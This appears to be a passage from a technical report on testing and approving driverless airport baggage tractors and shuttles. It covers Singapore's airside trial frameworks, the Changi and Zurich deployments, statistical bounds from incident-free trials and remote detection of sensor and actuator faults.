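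An accident on a public road in Singapore shows how difficult that decision can be. On 17 January 2026, an autonomous vehicle on road tests detected an object that was not on the road and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety officer on board saw no reason for the manoeuvre and took over, and the vehicle had a minor collision with a road divider. The Land Transport Authority (LTA, 2026) reviewed the accident with the operator, ComfortDelGro, and reported that in a simulation the vehicle would likely have completed the manoeuvre safely without the intervention.

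The vehicle might still fail under the airside criteria. It reacted to something that was not there, which arguably contributed to the collision, and the officer intervened because its behaviour looked dangerous. It would be unfair to blame the officer, who had only a second or two to judge an unexplained swerve. The case also shows that safety drivers can add risk as well as reduce it, because a handover at the wrong moment can cause a collision.

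The rule may also lead drivers to wait slightly too long before braking, because they know that one press of the brake could prolong a trial of 27,500 km. An airport can reduce this pressure by telling drivers that they will never be criticised for an unnecessary stop, and by having someone outside the project judge each intervention. Reviewers can use the vehicle's log of overrides and footage of the driver from an inward-facing camera.

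Unsatisfactory observations can lead to a suspension, a longer test or the end of the trial, but a failure does not automatically reset the count. The circular does not specify which consequence follows which event. It would help to write this down beforehand, for the same reason that pass criteria should be set before anyone sees the results.

Safety drivers need testing as well. They must hold an airfield driving permit, complete a training programme and pass practical tests that include handovers and unexpected vehicle behaviour. Well over a thousand hours of watching a tractor drive correctly would dull their attention, so the airport should also manage their alertness with inattention detectors, regular checks or planned rest. The same pool of drivers and remote operators should stay with the trial throughout.

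The vehicle's manufacturer or developer assesses whether these people are competent, which is a weak point because it has an interest in getting the trial started. The airside circular sets no pass mark. For the driverless shuttles in Punggol, a Singapore housing district, the safety operators' training had a pass mark of 90% (Sun, 2026, *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Transport, Ms Sun Xueling*).

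### Staged faults for the control centre

Phase 3 tests the remote-control centre and its staff. As well as normal driving, it covers the following conditions:

- Functions of the control centre fail during operations.
- The vehicle's sensors fail.
- Its on-board cameras fail.
- The vehicle gets stuck behind an obstacle.
- The control centre sends an unsafe command, if the system allows such commands.
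- The vehicle works in rain, if possible, and at night, if relevant.
- The vehicle goes outside its ODD.

Some of these mainly test the vehicle. If the control centre's screens go dark, the operator can do little, and the tractor has to respond without help. Elsewhere, the circular calls for a vehicle that detects a network problem or a technical failure to stop safely and stay stopped until a person has securely taken over. To test the unsafe command, a tester could stand a dummy in front of the tractor and have the operator tell it to proceed, which the tractor should not do. If the operator notices the dummy and withholds the command, the operator has acted correctly, but the run has not tested the tractor and the tester should repeat it.

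A camera failure tests the operator more. A tester might cover the front camera with a hood and see whether the alarm sounds, whether the operator notices that the picture is missing or out of date, and what the operator does next. The stuck-vehicle scenario tests judgement, because the operator has to tell from a few camera views whether a suitcase or a kneeling mechanic is in the lane.

Departures from the ODD are easier to stage for location than for weather, because a technician can manually drive the tractor to a road outside its approved area and try to start autonomous mode there.

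To pass, the centre has to monitor and control the vehicle effectively in real time, and the operator has to show competence and awareness of the whole situation. The criteria don't set a time limit in seconds, so one assessor might accept an operator who takes 40 seconds to notice a failed camera and another might not. A site that uses these criteria should add its own time limits.

The list also includes only single faults, but real faults can share a cause. A power cut could disable both the control centre and a roadside radio mast, and a thunderstorm could bring heavy rain, lidar errors and a weak data link within the same minute. A few combined tests would add little extra work to a phase that already includes 5,000 km of driving.

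Framework 2 puts the tests in a controlled environment away from live operations. Oddly, Framework 1, which is for vehicles with less of a track record, puts phase 3 on designated routes in the live environment, even though its text says the checks come before live operations. An airport could sensibly stage the faults in a closed area first, then drive the remaining distance on the live routes. The safety driver is on board in either case.

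### Credit for experience elsewhere

Framework 2 is open to a vehicle whose model and system have operated airside at other airports for at least a year. The fleet must have covered 46,000 km and completed 43,500 task cycles across all airports, with no aircraft or vehicle incident attributable to it. A vehicle used on public roads can also qualify after a year and 100,000 km without an attributable incident, but only if a comprehensive safety assessment finds that its functions suit the airside.

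The new airport then runs four phases. All of them again have a safety driver on board.

| Phase | Setting | Minimum duration | Load or passengers | Remote control centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled, no live operations | None | No | No |
| 2 | Live | 12 continuous weeks | Yes | Optional |
| 3 | Controlled, no live operations | None | No | Yes |
| 4 | Live | 8 continuous weeks | Yes | Yes |

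Phase 3 can begin before phase 2 has finished, but the vehicle has to pass it before phase 4. The pass criteria and the rain minimums are nearly the same as in Framework 1.

The required experience is at least as great as Framework 1's 41,000 km and 18,500 cycles, but it was gained elsewhere. Local testing is shorter and has no fixed distance. If one tractor drove 40 km every day, it would cover 3,360 km in the 12 weeks and 2,240 km in the eight, or 5,600 km in all.

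An airport may test several vehicles at once, but this doesn't shorten the trial because its length is set in weeks rather than kilometres. Even a large fleet therefore has to operate through nearly three months of changing weather, schedules and temporary obstacles. Framework 1 would be better if it also set a minimum number of weeks.

CAAS gives credit for earlier work at other airports but keeps the local rain test and the live trial, which seems a fair compromise. A developer learns a lot from a year of real work, and repeating 27,500 km at every new airport would take time without teaching much about basic braking or steering. But HORIBA MIRA's argument against approving a vehicle for Milton Keynes based on tests in Greenwich also applies to aprons. A tractor that has worked in a dry, cold place for a year has no record in tropical rain.

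The condition of no attributable incidents is less convincing. A fleet that has driven 46,000 kilometres without one qualifies, while a fleet that has driven a million kilometres and dented one baggage cart does not, although the second record is far better evidence. The rule also depends on who decides what is attributable, so a supplier could have a better chance of qualifying at an airport that blames the other driver than at one that investigates every scrape honestly. A limit on the rate of incidents, with serious ones reviewed separately, would be fairer.

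Credit also depends on the hardware, software and configuration staying the same. Routine updates and identical spare parts are allowed, as are adaptations to local traffic rules, weather or visual aids. The exception for adaptations needs some care, because teaching a tractor to recognise different signs may mean retraining the software that also recognises people, and the old record is weak evidence of how the retrained version will perform.

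Singapore has a similar short track for public roads. LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant to have a strong record of at least a year with several vehicles in similar uses. The steps that follow include a closed-circuit test, a demonstration on the actual site, a review of documents and an assessment of remote operations. The similar-use requirement is a useful addition because the airside framework counts kilometres at any airport, so a record from a quiet cargo apron could count towards work at a crowded passenger terminal.

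### Changi, from first trial to service

According to *autonomous tractor* (Mok, 2021), an article in Changi Airport's own magazine, the airport began a proof-of-technology trial of a driverless baggage tractor in October 2020 and later tested it in live conditions at Terminal 3. A safety operator sat in the tractor and could stop it. The pandemic had reduced airside traffic, which made it easier to find room for a trial but also meant the tractor met fewer vehicles than it would in a normal year.

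Airside International's *Automating the transport of baggage in Changi Airport* reports that the team moved on to a driverless trial in May 2021. The airport planned to start trials on live flights that August with SATS, a ground-handling company. Driverless tractors did not enter service until January 2026, four years and eight months after the first driverless trial, so a vehicle that can complete a run without a driver may still be years from doing so every day.

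The tractors now in service come from UISEE Technologies, according to Airport World. They made more than 5,000 test trips over nearly a year of trials before the launch that ACI Asia-Pacific reported on 20 January. Each has more than ten sensors and cameras meant to let it work day and night and in rain.

The published figures don't support reading this as a demonstration of Framework 1. The airport counted trips rather than the kilometres, hours and cycles used in the circular. Five thousand trips would total 41,000 km only if the average trip were 8.2 km. The trials must also have begun before the revised circular took effect at the end of July 2025, so the current frameworks could have governed only part of them. The airport has not published its incident and intervention counts either, so outsiders can't tell how easily the tractors passed.

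The two tractors carry bags between the baggage halls of Terminals 1 and 4. ACI Asia-Pacific reported plans for six more at Terminal 2 later in 2026, and for a fleet of 24 by 2027. The Terminal 2 route is harder because it runs from the baggage hall out to the busy aircraft stands. The circular calls for the airport to set detailed test items for new routes, so the tractors' record between Terminals 1 and 4 should not be enough to justify running them at Terminal 2 without a driver.

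In August 2026 the six tractors were still due later in the year, according to CAPA's *Changi Airport Group commences autonomous wheelchair deployment*. An overview page from Singapore's Ministry of Transport describes tractors as already carrying baggage between aircraft stands and baggage halls. This could mean the Terminal 2 service has started, but the page gives no number, date or terminal, and it may be a loose description of the tractors' intended job. The last firm count of driverless tractors in service is therefore two, which is 22 short of the airport's target.

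Some former baggage tractor drivers now supervise the autonomous tractors. *Opening Address by Mr Jeffrey Siow, Acting Minister for Transport* describes one driver, Ramesh Kumar Lachimpadi, who retrained over several months as a remote operator. Someone who has driven the route will know where loaders tend to block the view, which is hard to learn from a screen.

### Zurich takes the driver out first

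Zurich Airport has chosen a different order. Since early September 2026, two staff shuttles have driven without a safety person on board while a control centre monitors them, according to *Flughafen Zürich testet automatisierte Crew-Shuttles ohne Fahrer an Bord*, a report by the aviation news site airliners.de. The shuttles follow a fixed route that does not cross a taxiway. The first of these runs carried no passengers. The airport planned to let employees board after about four weeks and to keep the shuttles running until the end of the year.

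In Singapore's frameworks, the vehicle carries its load or passengers for thousands of kilometres or many weeks before the safety driver leaves. In Zurich, the shuttle first ran with nobody on board. Running empty avoids the risk to passengers, but the shuttle can still hit a pedestrian, and no one inside can brake. The fixed route limits that risk somewhat, and keeping the shuttle off taxiways rules out a collision with an aircraft, which would be the worst kind.

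The Zurich order, unlike Singapore's, tests how the vehicle operates without the unlogged help a safety driver may give. Even in phase 4, a safety driver sits in the vehicle and may hear a loose coupling, wave a hesitant colleague across the road or notice a cart door swinging open, none of which a log would record as an intervention. Other road users may also act differently when the driver's seat is empty. Under either Singapore framework, the first trip without the driver's help can be an ordinary working trip with a full load.

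An airport could combine the two by running the vehicle empty and without a safety driver for a few weeks after phase 4. The extra safety would be modest for a baggage tractor, because it carries no passengers and people outside are exposed to it whether or not it is carrying bags. The case is stronger for a shuttle, because passengers would otherwise be aboard when any problems the safety driver had been preventing first appeared.

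## How much does an incident-free trial prove?

A tractor that completes its trial without an incident may be very safe, or fairly unsafe but lucky. A short calculation shows how high its true incident rate could be. CAAS lists the results of such a calculation for every phase of Framework 1, next to the required distances.

### The zero-event bound

Assume that incidents occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The number of incidents over an exposure T then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the probability of having none is

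P(no incidents) = e^(−λT)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives

upper bound = −ln(1 − C) / T

The numerator is 3.00 at 95% confidence and 0.69 at 50%, so the 95% bound is three incidents divided by the distance. The table compares the formula's results with the circular's figures, all in incidents per 1,000 km.

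| Phase | Distance | Formula, 50% | Formula, 95% | CAAS, 50% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1,000 km | 0.693 | 2.996 | 0.69 and 2.99 |
| 1 | 2,500 km | 0.277 | 1.198 | 0.27 and 1.19 |
| 2 | 27,500 km | 0.025 | 0.109 | 0.025 and 0.109 |
| 3 and 4, each | 5,000 km | 0.139 | 0.599 | 0.138 and 0.599 |

The circular mentions only "statistical modelling", but the match leaves little doubt about the method. The small differences look like rounding.

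The 95% means that a tractor with a true rate of 0.109 incidents per 1,000 km, or one every 9,200 km, would have only a 5% chance of completing phase 2 without an incident. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the tractor's true rate is below the bound. At the 50% bound, one incident every 39,700 km, the chance of an incident-free phase 2 would be 50%. A supplier who quotes the 50% bound can therefore advertise a rate 4.3 times lower from the same trial.

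Phase 2 is good at screening out bad vehicles. One that averages an incident every 5,000 km has a 0.4% chance of passing. Phase 2 is much worse at distinguishing mediocre vehicles from good ones. A vehicle that averages an incident every 20,000 km passes a quarter of the time, and one that averages an incident every 100,000 km fails about a quarter of the time.

### From 5,000 trips to a million kilometres

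ACI Asia-Pacific gave no distance or incident count for Changi's 5,000 test trips. If the trips averaged 4 km and were all incident-free, the tractors covered 20,000 km, and the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 0.15 per 1,000 km, or one every 6,700 km.

Counting trips avoids having to guess the distance. Five thousand clean trips give an upper bound of one incident in about 1,670 trips. At that rate, the 24 tractors planned for 2027 would have an incident about every three and a half days if each made 20 trips a day. The true rate is probably much lower, but the trips alone can't show that.

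An airport would need 3 million incident-free kilometres to show that the incident rate is no higher than one per million kilometres. Twenty-four tractors each driving 40 km a day would take eight and a half years to cover that distance, and by then the airport would surely have changed the software and much of the hardware.

Hong Kong's airport may already have enough exposure. Its fleet of about 50 driverless cargo tractors has covered several million kilometres since 2019, according to *香港机场无人车运营7年，50台4级自动驾驶牵引车行驶数百万公里* (空警世界, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina. But without an incident count, that distance can't be used to put a bound on the incident rate. An airport with such a fleet could help the industry by publishing both numbers together.

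### What one incident changes

If incidents occur during the trial, the bound becomes the rate at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is 5%. It has no simple formula, but any statistics package can calculate it. The bounds for a trial as long as phase 2 are as follows.

| Incidents | Number that replaces 3.00 | 95% bound per 1,000 km | Total distance needed to get back to 0.109 |
|---|---|---|---|
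| 0 | 3.00 | 0.109 | 27,500 km |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.173 | 43,500 km |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.229 | 57,800 km |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.282 | 71,200 km |

One incident raises the bound by 58%, and the tractor must then drive another 16,000 km without an incident to return the bound to its previous value. Ten tractors each driving 40 km a day could cover that distance in 40 days.

The same calculation shows how large the flaw in Framework 2's entry condition can be. A trial of 46,000 km without an incident qualifies, with a 95% upper bound of one incident every 15,400 km. A trial of a million kilometres with one incident, a dented baggage cart, does not qualify, even though its upper bound is one incident every 211,000 km, a rate almost 14 times lower.

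Restarting the count after each incident causes a different problem, because it gives the tractor more chances to pass by luck. A tractor whose true incident rate equals the phase 2 bound has a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reviewers should therefore ask for the results of every attempt, including those the supplier abandoned. If the supplier says it found and fixed the cause of an incident, reviewers need evidence of the fix, and the kilometres before it were driven with different software.

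### The mileage argument

The argument that driving alone cannot prove safety became widely known in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND. Crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The report calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

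That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require around 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, recalls that he and Bev Littlewood had already made this argument for software in 1993. Their example was a claim that an airliner has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per hour. The flying done before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence the engineers already had in that claim.

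Derek Jones, another member of the list, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it depends on a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before regulators allow mass use, a decision that would already have been made by the time 100,000 cars were on the road.

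Strigini's argument is the more convincing, and it is even stronger for a controlled site, which will never have 100,000 vehicles. Changi's 24 tractors would need more than 1,200 years to cover 440 million km. Mine trucks drive further, but Roy Hill's had covered only roughly 6 million km. Even with no deaths, that distance would set an upper limit on the death rate of one per 2 million km, compared with an actual rate of about one per 148 million km on US roads.

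The argument is much weaker for minor incidents, because they are frequent enough to count. Kalra and Paddock accept that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable crash and injury rates if the cars performed perfectly. A site can likewise use a trial to learn about scrapes, route departures and blocked roads. Evidence about deaths has to come mainly from other sources, such as braking tests, barriers and analysis of how a person could end up in front of a vehicle.

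### Comparing the vehicle with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for US drivers, or about 1.2 per million kilometres. The phase 2 bound of 109 per million kilometres is about 90 times as high.

This comparison is unfair to the tractor in at least one way, because CAAS counts a collision with any object, or any departure from the planned route, as an incident. A driver who nudges a traffic cone in a car park doesn't report a crash. Road speeds, distances and hazards also differ so much from those on an apron that the road rate is little help in setting a target for a baggage tractor.

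A trial's incident rate is best compared with the rate for people driving the same kind of vehicle on the same site. Published incident rates per kilometre for human-driven baggage tractors or crewed haul trucks are hard to find, perhaps because sites have had little reason to log distance. An airport can produce its own figure by fitting trackers to its crewed tractors for a year before the trial and applying the same reporting rules to both fleets.

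If the crewed tractors have ten incidents in 200,000 km, or one every 20,000 km, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 60,000 km without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Ten tractors at 40 km a day would finish in five months, so the comparison is practical. However, with only ten incidents, the true rate for the crewed tractors could plausibly be anywhere between one every 11,000 km and one every 42,000 km. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as a known number, which is reasonable with data from a whole country but not from one airport.

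Two opposing biases also affect the comparison with crewed tractors. Driverless tractors record their own collisions, but a human driver may not report a minor one, so the crewed fleet can look safer than it is. Airports tend to start driverless tractors on their easiest routes, which favors the driverless fleet. A fair comparison uses only the crewed tractors' record on those routes, which leaves even fewer incidents to count.

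### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that nothing important changes during or after the trial. Strigini agrees with another safety engineer, Phil Koopman, that such assumptions are normally wrong. Strigini still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under the best possible conditions will also fail under real ones. The next table shows how much the phase 2 bound changes when one assumption at a time is false. The examples are invented, except for the night distance.

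| Assumption | How it could fail | 95% bound per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| All of them hold | | 0.11 |
| Staff report every incident | They report half | 0.22 |
| The rate is constant | Night is different, and only 8,250 km were at night | 0.36 |
| The software stays the same | The developer replaces it after 20,000 km | 0.40 |
| The safety driver hides no failures | The driver prevents nine incidents in ten and nobody counts them | 1.09 |

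If staff report only half of all incidents, a record with no reports is consistent with an incident rate twice as high as it would be under full reporting. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that US figures omit 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, and a scraped baggage cart is probably at least as likely to go unreported. At airports in Singapore, the vehicle's recorder should log the force of any impact, and operators should keep the data for at least 30 days. Comparing the log with the incident reports every two or three weeks, before the older data is deleted, could reveal unreported impacts.

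A safety driver can lower the incident count, just as poor reporting can. If the driver prevents nine incidents in ten, the vehicle on its own could have ten times the observed rate. Under the CAAS pass criteria, this can happen only if reviewers wrongly excuse interventions or the driver's help is never logged. A cautious reviewer can calculate the bound twice, first counting only the clearly necessary interventions and then adding the doubtful ones. Two doubtful interventions would raise the bound from 0.109 to 0.229.

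Variation in the incident rate with conditions matters most in heavy rain, where the trial requires only 150 minutes of driving. If those minutes are incident-free, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one incident every 50 minutes. A tractor that averages one incident per hour in heavy rain would have an 8% chance of completing the 150 minutes without one. The 27,500 km in phase 2 improve this bound only if some of them were also in heavy rain. A trial of new tractors also provides little evidence about how they will behave with worn brakes and scratched lidar covers.

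Kilometres driven before a software change may not count as evidence for the software that replaces it. After a change to the sensors or to the software that interprets their data, CAAS may ask the operator to repeat the closed-area tests, but not the live phases. That is sensible if the change is small. But an operator who adds together the kilometres from before and after the change is assuming that it made nothing worse.

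Kilometres may also not be fully independent of each other. When ten tractors run the same software on the same road during the same shift, they face nearly the same conditions, so all ten may succeed or fail together. If the 5,000 trips at Changi came in groups of ten that succeeded or failed together, they would amount to only 500 independent tests, and the bound would rise from one incident in 1,670 trips to one in 167.

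*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem with autonomous vehicles as one example, and reports that seeing some failures can allow confidence in a bound to grow to certainty. A plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that a long run without failures might be the same easy test repeated many times, while a few scattered failures show that the tests vary.

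The last assumption is that the trial resembles the service that follows it. Some situations are so rare that a trial may never include them. Take a hazard that arises on average once in 5,000 trips, such as a fuel spill across the lane. The chance that it never arises in 5,000 trips is

(1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.37

A site probably has many hazards as rare as this. If there are 20, the trial will miss about seven of them on average, and in service one of those seven will occur roughly every 680 trips. The trial would need 15,000 trips to reduce the chance of missing any particular hazard to 5%.

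### Small routes and staged hazards

Developers of vehicles for controlled sites can reply that they face an easier problem than robotaxi makers do. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the operating domain of self-driving vehicles as too large to test exhaustively. But a baggage route has perhaps a dozen junctions, and in 5,000 trips the tractor passes through each one 5,000 times, while a robotaxi with the same mileage might pass through most of its junctions only once.

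The reply holds for hazards that the site manager can hold constant, such as kerbs, slopes, painted lines and radio dead spots, and a small ODD reduces the driving needed to test those. It is weaker for people, aircraft and weather. After a few hundred quiet mornings, another one adds very little evidence, and the tractor still hasn't encountered a mechanic kneeling behind a cargo loader.

Staging a rare hazard is usually quicker than waiting for it. If the fuel spill arises once in 5,000 trips, testers can lay a harmless liquid across a closed lane and run the tractor at it 300 times in a week or two. Three hundred successes give a 95% bound of 1% on the chance that the tractor mishandles a spill. Multiplying the two figures gives

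1/5,000 × 1/100 = 1/500,000

so spills should cause no more than about one incident in 500,000 trips. Ordinary driving would need 1.5 million clean trips to support the same figure.

This saving depends on somebody thinking of the hazard, on the estimate of one in 5,000 being about right, and on the staged spill resembling a real one in the ways that affect the sensors. If real spills happen three times as often at night, or jet fuel reflects laser light differently from the test liquid, the result could be very inaccurate. The runs also need to vary, because 300 repeats with the same puddle in the same sunlight provide little more evidence than one.

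Simulation allows far more variation than staged tests. A developer can run a kneeling mechanic in 100,000 combinations of light, distance and clothing overnight. But the simulated mechanic behaves as the programmers expect, and simulated lidar may not reproduce the reflections from a wet fuselage. A developer can check the simulation by running the staged tests in it too and comparing where the vehicle stops. If the stopping points differ by a metre, for example, the other simulated results are less trustworthy.

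Neither method finds hazards that nobody has imagined. Only exposure on the site helps with those, and it helps slowly, as the zero-event bound shows.

### Adding what the engineers already know

The zero-event bound depends only on the number of incident-free kilometres, so over the same distance it is the same for a tractor with three independent braking systems as for one with a single worn brake. Strigini considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, since nobody develops a vehicle without taking many precautions.

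The standard method is Bayesian inference, in which the engineer starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible incident rate before the trial, and then updates it with the trial results. But nobody really has a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape the engineer assumes for the prior, which risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

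Conservative Bayesian inference requires the engineer to state only a partial belief, for example "I am 80% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 km". Many priors fit this statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method finds the one among them that gives the most pessimistic answer.

For a clean trial, the pessimistic prior is simple enough to work out by hand. Call the engineer's confidence q, the strict rate in the statement a, and the limit that the site wants to demonstrate b. In the worst case, the vehicle has a probability q of having a rate of exactly a, the highest that the belief allows, and a probability 1 − q of having a rate just above b, which makes a bad vehicle as hard as possible to detect. The chances of a clean trial are e^(−aT) and e^(−bT), so Bayes' rule gives

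confidence that the rate is within b = q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−(b − a)T))

If a is one incident per 100,000 km and b is one per 10,000 km, the incident-free distance needed to reach 95% confidence depends strongly on how confident the engineer was before the trial.

| Confidence before the trial | Clean distance needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 km |
| 80% | 17,300 km |
| 50% | 32,700 km |
| 20% | 48,100 km |
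| Zero-event bound, no prior | 30,000 km |

An engineer with good reasons for 80% confidence can save more than 12,000 km of driving. An engineer who starts at 50% needs slightly more driving than the zero-event bound requires. The belief also has to be stricter than the limit. If the engineer is 80% confident only that the rate is below the limit itself, one in 10,000 km, the conservative answer stays at 80% however far the tractor drives. This is because the pessimistic prior puts good vehicles exactly at the limit and bad ones just over it, so the engineer cannot use a trial to distinguish them.

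The weak point is the first number, because raising it from 80% to 90% halves the length of the trial. People who don't gain from a short trial should choose it, and they should write it down with their reasons before the driving begins. Those reasons will mostly be the evidence in the safety case, such as the braking tests, the hazard analysis and the record at other sites.

Researchers have extended the method to vehicles whose software changes. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), one extension lets an engineer carry over evidence from before a software change by assuming that the change was an improvement. Another combines the earlier record with some prior confidence that the software has no faults. This second extension looks hard to justify for a driverless tractor, because software that recognises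 people relies on machine learning, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* points out that nobody can expect such software to be free of faults.

The 2026 paper also describes "confidence bootstrapping", an approach by Bishop and colleagues that sizes each stage of deployment by how much failure-free operation the existing evidence can support. The operator accepts a small exposure at first, and a failure-free record from that stage then justifies a larger one.

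The approach suits an airport that is adding tractors. After an incident-free phase 2, the true rate could still be as high as 0.109 incidents per 1,000 km. At that rate, two tractors each driving 40 km a day would have a 77% chance of a month without an incident, and 24 tractors would have a 4% chance. An airport that starts with two will probably have time to investigate its first incident before it has a second.

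## How are failing sensors and actuators detected from a distance?

A tractor passes its trial with new brake pads and clean lidar covers. Six months later, the pads are thinner, a camera bracket has worked loose and exhaust has left a greasy film on one lidar. The safety driver who could have noticed the tractor stopping late is no longer on board, so the vehicle and the control centre have to detect these changes from data, ideally before they contribute to an incident.

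The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 distinguishes three stages of such a problem. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a leak in a brake line. An error is a difference between an actual value and the correct one, such as low brake pressure. A failure is the loss of an intended behaviour, as when a tractor doesn't stop. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes failure from degradation, in which a function still works but less well. Health monitoring is most useful while the vehicle is only degraded.

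### From the brake line to the control room

Suppose a baggage tractor has a leak in its brake system. The pressure sensor reads too low for the command the brake controller has just received. The controller stores a fault code and passes it to the main computer, which keeps the vehicle going, slows it or stops it. The telemetry software adds the time, position and speed and transmits the message. A server in the control centre compares the code with its alarm rules and puts a warning on the operator's screen.

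The warning can get lost at any of these steps. The brake line may have no pressure sensor, or the controller's limit may be too loose. The radio link may drop, or the server may list the fault code among many minor notices. The only way to be sure the warning gets through is to create a fault on the vehicle and check that the alarm appears at the remote station, as Singapore's trials do with staged camera failures. A site can repeat this for each important component, for example by unplugging a pressure sensor on a parked tractor.

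A screen can also mislead by showing old data. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the safety software of a driverless race car that a crew monitors from a trackside base station. The car sends telemetry five times a second to save bandwidth. The data includes speed, desired speed, position, position accuracy, distance from the planned path, engine temperature and the reason for the latest emergency stop. If such a link freezes, a badly designed screen will keep displaying the last healthy values. The screen should therefore show the age of each value, and blank the value or change its colour after a second or two without an update.

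### Heartbeats, self-tests and data checks

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, the receiver treats the sender as failed. Harder and colleagues use heartbeats at several levels. Individual programs, such as the ones that control speed and steering, send them to a monitoring program. The car's low-level hardware shuts off the engine if the driving software stops sending them, and the car halts if it no longer receives them from the base station.

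The receiver should run on separate hardware so that it still works if the processor sending the heartbeat fails. If a tractor's heartbeat comes every 0.1 s and the receiver waits for three missed beats, a tractor at 15 km/h travels 1.25 m before the receiver responds. A shorter time limit would reduce that distance, but ordinary radio delays would then stop the tractor more often.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. A lidar's software can send perfect heartbeats while mud covers the lidar.

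In a built-in self-test, a component checks itself, usually at start-up. A brake actuator might apply full pressure while the tractor is parked and confirm that the pressure rises and holds. CAAS expects a vehicle to verify automatically that its navigation and obstacle detection equipment works. A self-test is good at finding broken electronics, but a lidar that tests its own laser and detector may not detect that its bracket has bent.

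Range checks reject values that are impossible or dangerous. The race car's software limits the steering angle to 24 degrees at low speed and 10 degrees above 100 mph, and reduces larger commands to the limit. This protects the car but can hide a fault, because a controller that keeps sending excessive angles is faulty. The software should therefore count the commands it reduces and report the total.

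Timing checks find data that is late, missing or old. The race car's satellite receivers report its position 20 times a second, and at 150 mph it covers more than 3 m between reports. A tractor at 15 km/h covers 21 cm in the same time, so it can tolerate a few missing reports.

Old data is harder to spot than missing data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a survey of camera, lidar and radar faults, describes frozen sensors that repeat their last good frame, with every value in range and every message on time. It recommends checking timestamps and frame numbers. If the camera's software puts a new timestamp on the old image, that check misses the fault, but the vehicle can still compare consecutive images. If two are identical while the vehicle is moving, the camera has frozen.

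Delay has a similar effect. A toolkit from the survey's research team adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data, including camera or lidar delays of up to 0.8 s. In that time, a tractor at 15 km/h moves 3.3 m.

Even careful designs can leave signals unchecked. Harder and colleagues list the signals in their software next to the safety check that covers each one, and several have none, including wheel speed and the raw lidar points. The missing check on wheel speed is surprising because the speed controller depends on that signal and will accelerate the car if the sensor reads too low. Making such a list is still useful for any operator because it makes missing checks easy to see.

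### Agreement between sensors

A vehicle can check one sensor against another. The race car combines two satellite receivers with inertial sensors and wheel speed to estimate its position 100 times a second. If the estimate becomes too uncertain, the software falls back on the more accurate but slower satellite receiver, and the car reduces its speed to match.

When two sensors disagree, the vehicle can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can use voting to reject a reading that differs from the other two. Harder and colleagues ruled out voting because their car has too few sensors of most kinds and the race rules forbid adding more. Baggage tractor operators face no such rule, but a third sensor costs money and adds another part that can break.

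Voting also fails when the sensors share a problem. Two lidars behind the same dirty window will agree and both be wrong. Possenti and colleagues warn that combining sensors works best when their faults are independent, as when low sun blinds a camera but leaves the radar unaffected. They also describe faults that combine. For example, a small crack in a lens lets in moisture, and the condensation scatters light in patterns that look like ordinary clutter. A monitor designed for single faults may miss such combinations.

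Calibration drift is hard to detect because every sensor involved can be working properly. The vehicle's software relies on knowing exactly where each sensor points, and vibration, temperature, ageing or a poor repair can change that. If a camera turns by one degree, an object 20 m away appears 35 cm to one side of its true position. The image is still sharp and the camera passes its self-test, but the camera and the lidar now give different positions for the same worker.

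Software can detect the drift by checking whether edges in the camera image line up with edges in the lidar data. On controlled sites, surveyors have already measured the positions of lamp posts and building corners, so a tractor passing a lamp post can also compare the direction it measures with the direction expected from the survey. If one tractor is off by a degree on every pass, its sensor has probably moved, but if every tractor is off at the same post, something has probably hit the post and shifted it.

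### Comparing commands with motion

An actuator's job is to produce motion, so the best check is whether the right motion followed the command. The difference between the expected and the measured value is called a residual. Take the warehouse truck whose brakes delivered 1.0 m/s² on dry, level concrete at commissioning. A full-brake stop on the same floor now gives 0.8 m/s²:

residual = expected − measured = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 m/s²

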